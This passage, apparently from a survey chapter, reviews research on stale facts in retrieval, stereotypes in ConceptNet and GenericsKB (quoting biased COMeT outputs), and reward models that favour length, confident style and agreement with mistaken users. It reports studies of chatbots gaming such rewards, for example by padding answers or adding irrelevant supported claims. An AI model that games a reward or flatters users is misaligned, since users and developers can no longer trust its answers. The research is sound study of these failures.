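Even a model that weighs memory and text sensibly will make mistakes if its source is faulty. A fact can be out of date, such as the name of a prime minister. A long revision history in Wikidata may be a warning sign. In earlier work on questions that included changing and disputed facts, edit frequency predicted how a model would respond to a contradicting document better than the subject's popularity did.

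Jeripity Venkata tried the same measure on questions about films, books and other stable facts, and it predicted nothing. Subjects averaged about 70 edits whether they were obscure or famous, and many edits presumably had nothing to do with the fact in question. A revision count is therefore a poor detector unless one already knows that the fact is the kind that changes. Another possible check is to ask a model the same question in several ways, since conflicting facts in its memory can produce different answers.

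The usual remedy for an outdated fact is to retrieve a current document, because retraining is expensive and a model may fail to recall a newly trained fact when the prompt is worded differently. The experiments with false sentences suggest that recent models would nearly always follow the retrieved document. They would follow an old document just as often, so the developer has to keep the collection up to date. A correction is least likely to work when the old fact is famous and the model has already included it in its output. In that case, Llama 4 Maverick followed the new text only 54% of the time.

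A fact can also be correct but apply to a different sense of a word. For example, the rule that someone who runs *X* manages *X* holds for companies but not for computer programs. McKenna and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues detect the difference from the types of the entities. They use software to link each name to a knowledge base and assign it one of 48 types, such as person or location. The rule then applies only to the entity types it was learned for.

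Cheng and colleagues checked 50 pairs from each of two test sets in which they had replaced the original entities with others of the same type, and found the logic sound in all 100. This supports the method, but it doesn't show how many errors the types prevented. Types also can't distinguish between senses of a word that apply to the same kinds of entity. "She left the bank" can mean that she resigned or that she walked out of the door, and the bank is an organisation in both. Attention weights that depend on the context, like those in KAR, can help in such cases. When the program can't identify an entity, it assigns the type "thing", which rules out very little.

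### Stereotypes in common-sense knowledge

Common-sense knowledge bases can also contain stereotypes, because volunteers and web pages supplied much of their content. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined ConceptNet and GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites. ConceptNet contains the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). A model that receives this triple along with a story about a lawyer gets a new spurious cue from the resource that was meant to supply relevant knowledge.

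The researchers chose 329 words for professions, religions, genders and origins, and collected more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that contain them. They turned the triples into sentences and hid the name of the group so that it couldn't influence the result. One program then judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral in sentiment, and another judged its regard, meaning how favourably it presents the group. For a group *t*, the negative score is the percentage of its statements that are negative:

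*O*⁻(*t*) = 100 × |*S*ₜ⁻| / |*S*ₜ|

Of the ConceptNet triples, 4.5% were positive or negative in sentiment and 3.4% were positive or negative in regard. For the GenericsKB sentences, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between groups. Negative regard reached 17% for one group in ConceptNet and 100% for one in GenericsKB.

These programs detect prejudice only roughly. Crowdworkers agreed with the sentiment labels for 83.1% of the ConceptNet statements and 70.3% of the GenericsKB ones, but most ConceptNet statements are neutral and easy to agree on. Crowdworkers saw prejudice in only 34% of the ConceptNet statements that the regard program marked as prejudiced, although the program found 70% of the statements they considered prejudiced. For the sentiment program, these figures were 53% and 26%. Some positive or negative statements also aren't stereotypes,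 because they describe what a profession actually does. The overall percentages are therefore better for comparing the two resources than for estimating how much prejudice each contains.

Models that learn from ConceptNet can reproduce its biases. COMeT, a version of the early language model GPT fine-tuned to write new common-sense triples, generated the claims that Mexicans cause poverty and Muslims cause terrorism. About 25% of its statements about religious groups portrayed them negatively. Some of this bias may instead come from GPT's earlier training on a large amount of human writing.

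As a simple remedy, Mehrabi and colleagues removed every triple that either program marked as positive or negative and retrained COMeT. Crowdworkers then rated 60.5% of its triples as neutral, up from 55.8%, but the share they rated as valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. By the programs' measures, the share of neutral statements rose by less than one percentage point. The filter probably removed useful knowledge along with the prejudice, and it couldn't change what GPT had learned in pretraining. The experiment tested only the generation of triples, not whether a classifier with access to the filtered ConceptNet would rely less on a person's group when predicting a label.

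## Outside facts in models trained on human preferences

Chatbot developers also train models on people's preferences between whole answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. Like SNLI's labels, the comparisons record a person's choice but not the reason for it, so the reward model can use any feature that preferred answers tend to share as a cue.

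Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score for answer *y* to question *x*, with *y*₁ the preferred answer and *y*₂ the rejected one. The usual loss for each comparison is

−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns the difference in scores into the probability that a reader prefers *y*₁. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

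Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model can detect length but can't check facts. The reward model minimises its loss by always scoring the longer answer log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained to maximise these scores can then score higher by writing more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that such training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. It also cites evidence that matching the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

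Length is sometimes relevant, since some questions call for a long answer. The same paper cites two attempts to remove the link between length and score. Both more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people favoured the longer answer.

### Siding with a mistaken user

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how much five reward models rely on the user's opinion. They took questions for which a reward model already scored the correct option highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each model's preference matched the suggestion.

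| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

This directly measures reliance on a cue because the question and its correct answer stay the same. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, agreed with mistaken users about as often as with correct ones.

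The effect of length varied more. DeBERTa favoured correct answers to maths problems when they were padded from about 170 words to 480. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, marked down the padded answers and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

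*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how style affects five reward models, using comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter, plainer answer. The models agreed with those people only 20% to 51% of the time. Selecting the comparisons this way exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a few people may have picked the plainer answer by mistake, and a perfect reward model would disagree with them too.

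### Looking facts up before scoring

A reward model that can check an answer can rely less on the answer's length or tone. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023), a reward model called Themis can use seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter and Google Search. It first writes whether it needs a tool, then calls the tool, reads the result, writes a short rationale and gives a score. Training combines the pairwise loss with the usual next-word loss on the tool calls and the reasoning.

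The training set has 13,604 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. When a source supplied only the right answer, GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. The table compares Themis with an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, Vicuna-7B, both trained on questions for all the tools. It shows the share of test pairs in which each model scored the right answer higher than the wrong one.

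| Tool | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100.0% |
| Code interpreter | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Wikipedia | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google Search | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Several tools | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| All questions | 75.6% | 93.3% |

Search made the results worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the mixed sources of those questions, many of them from Reddit. The calculator could help only a little because the ordinary model was already right 94% of the time. Either the sums were easy or the model could recognize wrong answers by their wording.

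The researchers also altered the tool results. For example, they changed a weather report from sun to rain, which made the previously correct answer wrong. Themis nearly always changed its preference to match, so it uses the content of the results. It would presumably follow a faulty result just as readily. But the researchers didn't vary length, style or the user's opinion, so the study measures how often Themis agrees with the labels, not whether it relies on any of those cues.

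Themis's gains may not transfer well to other datasets. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) ran Themis on four other sets of comparisons, and it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing. They acknowledge that their set-up may have caused the low scores. Themis's code tool also expects test cases, which ordinary comparisons don't include.

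A later system, *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), did much better on long answers. It is a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. To make each training pair, a language model answered a question once with a relevant document and once without, and the answer written with the document counted as better. OpenReward picked the better answer in 91.3% of new pairs made this way. RM-R1, a reward model without tools, reached 68.0% after further training on OpenReward's training pairs. Both models could learn any stylistic difference between the two kinds of answer, so style alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

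Search access alone raised GPT-4o's score from 54.1% to 62.8% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 58.3% to 63.2%, both still far below OpenReward's. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, OpenReward scored 77.7%. The best rival without tools scored 78.5% but was trained on about fifteen times as many examples.

Some of the labels in the main test may also be wrong. On medical questions, GPT-4o without tools chose the answer labeled better only 44% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 33%. These models may have preferred fluent but unsupported answers, or the answer written from the document may not always have been better. Hu and colleagues argue that search makes a reward model rely less on fluency and length, but they measured only accuracy.

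### Judges that search and run code

Developers often use a language model instead of a human to compare answers. Findeis and colleagues gave such a judge three tools. One splits an answer into factual claims and checks each by web search, one runs code, and one checks calculations. The judge decides which tools suit the answers, runs them, and considers the results when choosing an answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge chooses instead.

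They tested this on pairs of answers with a known right choice. For LongFact, they inserted one to three factual errors into one of two long answers. For APPS, they paired correct solutions to hard programming problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For two sets of maths problems, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table shows results for two GPT-4o judges. The first was asked only to pick the better answer, while the second was given the longer ArenaHard instructions, which include writing its own answer first.

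| Test | Simple judge | With tools | ArenaHard judge | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 63% | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| APPS | | | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | 75.4% | 92.8% | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On LongFact, better instructions alone produced most of the improvement that the tools did. Human annotators, when they expressed a preference, were right about 77% of the time. On 116 maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the ArenaHard judge without tools beat every version with them. On simple coding tasks, where ordinary judges were already more than 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the surrounding procedure did not noticeably improve its judgements.

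Tools could also lead the judge to assess the wrong thing. The researchers inspected 30 mistakes, and nine involved an unsuitable tool. In some of these, the judge fact-checked answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate answer over the refusal.

The APPS result comes closest to evidence about a shortcut. Judges without tools chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured the style of GPT-4's code. If so, running the programs helped the judges choose the correct one despite a misleading cue. But all the correct programs came from one source and all the wrong ones from another, and the researchers did not rewrite any program in the other style to see whether the verdict changed. The rest of the study measures only how often judges made the right choice.

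Some judges from 2026 use tools more selectively. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) first relies on what it has learned, searches the web only if it is uncertain, and can abstain. The judge in *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) evaluates programming explanations and searches when one contains a technical claim it can check, such as how a library function behaves.

### Irrelevant facts that earn a reward

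Checking facts can create a new cue if the reward counts every supported claim. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined five methods of training language models to be more accurate. One of them, FactGRPO, splits an answer into *T* claims, finds that evidence supports *S* of them, and includes this term in the reward:

*S* / (1 + *T*)

An answer with three supported claims out of four scores 3/5 = 0.60. An answer with 15 out of 20 is equally accurate but scores 15/21 = 0.71. Supported claims count even if they don't answer the question, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

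Amatya and colleagues retrained all five methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found no significant overall improvement over the original model. Their FactGRPO training was much shorter than the published version, so the method may do better with the full training. The usual measures of factual accuracy have the same fault as the reward. Discarding irrelevant claims lowered the measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

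### Pairs that isolate what matters

Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adds knowledge to the comparisons instead of the scoring. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, much as a classifier learns from counterfactual examples.

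A second set of pairs teaches the model what to ignore. Crome takes two existing answers, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, if a polished answer and a rambling one about photosynthesis appear under a question about train tickets, neither is any use, so the polish should earn nothing. Nobody has to name the cue or edit it. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

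−Σ log *σ*(Δ) − ½ Σ [log *σ*(Δ) + log *σ*(−Δ)]

The first sum covers pairs with a preferred answer, and the second covers ties. Each term in the second sum is smallest when the scores are equal.

A reward model trained on ties between off-topic answers could learn to ignore polish only when both answers are off topic. Srivastava and colleagues also tried on-topic ties, made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Training with on-topic ties gave the best results on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of RewardBench items without changing their meaning, while off-topic ties gave the best results on RewardBench itself. Both kinds gave better results than training without ties.

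The main tests compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds answers taken from other questions. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of six set-ups, and it did worse on harder chat questions in three.

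A reward model can score well on RewardBench by relying on spurious cues. Findeis and colleagues cite a warning that the benchmark's correct maths solutions consistently have fewer steps than the wrong ones. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in its successor, RewardBench 2, length and formatting often indicate the rejected answer, and apologetic refusals in the safety questions always have the same label. A reward model could therefore raise its safety score by favouring refusals. Crome seems to have done more than favour refusals, because when it chose among a chatbot's answers, the chatbot complied with fewer harmful requests but refused harmless ones about as often as before.

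Because reWordBench alters the wording, it is a better measure of reliance on irrelevant features. The table shows results for a version of Crome that used a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, to write the pairs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 points |
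| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

When reWordBench altered the questions, Crome's score fell about three points less than that of ordinary training, but hardly less than RRM's. Crome already had most of its lead over RRM on the original questions. Crome therefore made the reward model better at judging answers, but did little more than RRM to make it ignore irrelevant changes. reWordBench also doesn't test whether the model sides with a mistaken user.

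### Removing a cue by name

A developer who knows which cue is irrelevant can remove it from a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal states for long correct answers and for short ones, and took the difference as a direction *p* of length 1. They then removed that direction from each internal state *h* before scoring:

*h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

In DeBERTa, the method cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses.

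BiasReducer prepares several such corrections, for cues like length and confidence, and applies those that most affect the scores on a new dataset. On the comparisons where people preferred the plainer answer, it raised average accuracy from 33% to 51%, while retraining by RRM's method reached about 38%. Chatbots trained with a corrected reward model were also less wordy and flattered users less, while the judged quality of their answers stayed about the same. Like the test of mistaken users, these results concern the cue itself.

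Correcting for one cue may shift the problem to another. Length, formatting and confidence often occur together, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a chatbot can no longer gain reward from one of them, it will exploit the others.

A reward model may also fail to follow a stated rule. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that a Gemma model had expressed when guided by Claude's constitution. The reward model scores answers on a weighted list of named behaviours. The constitution discourages flattery and undue agreement, but the fitted model still rewarded them. Requiring every undesirable behaviour to have a weight of zero or less made the scores less sensitive to the user's opinion. This constraint only affects behaviours that the developer has listed and marked as undesirable.
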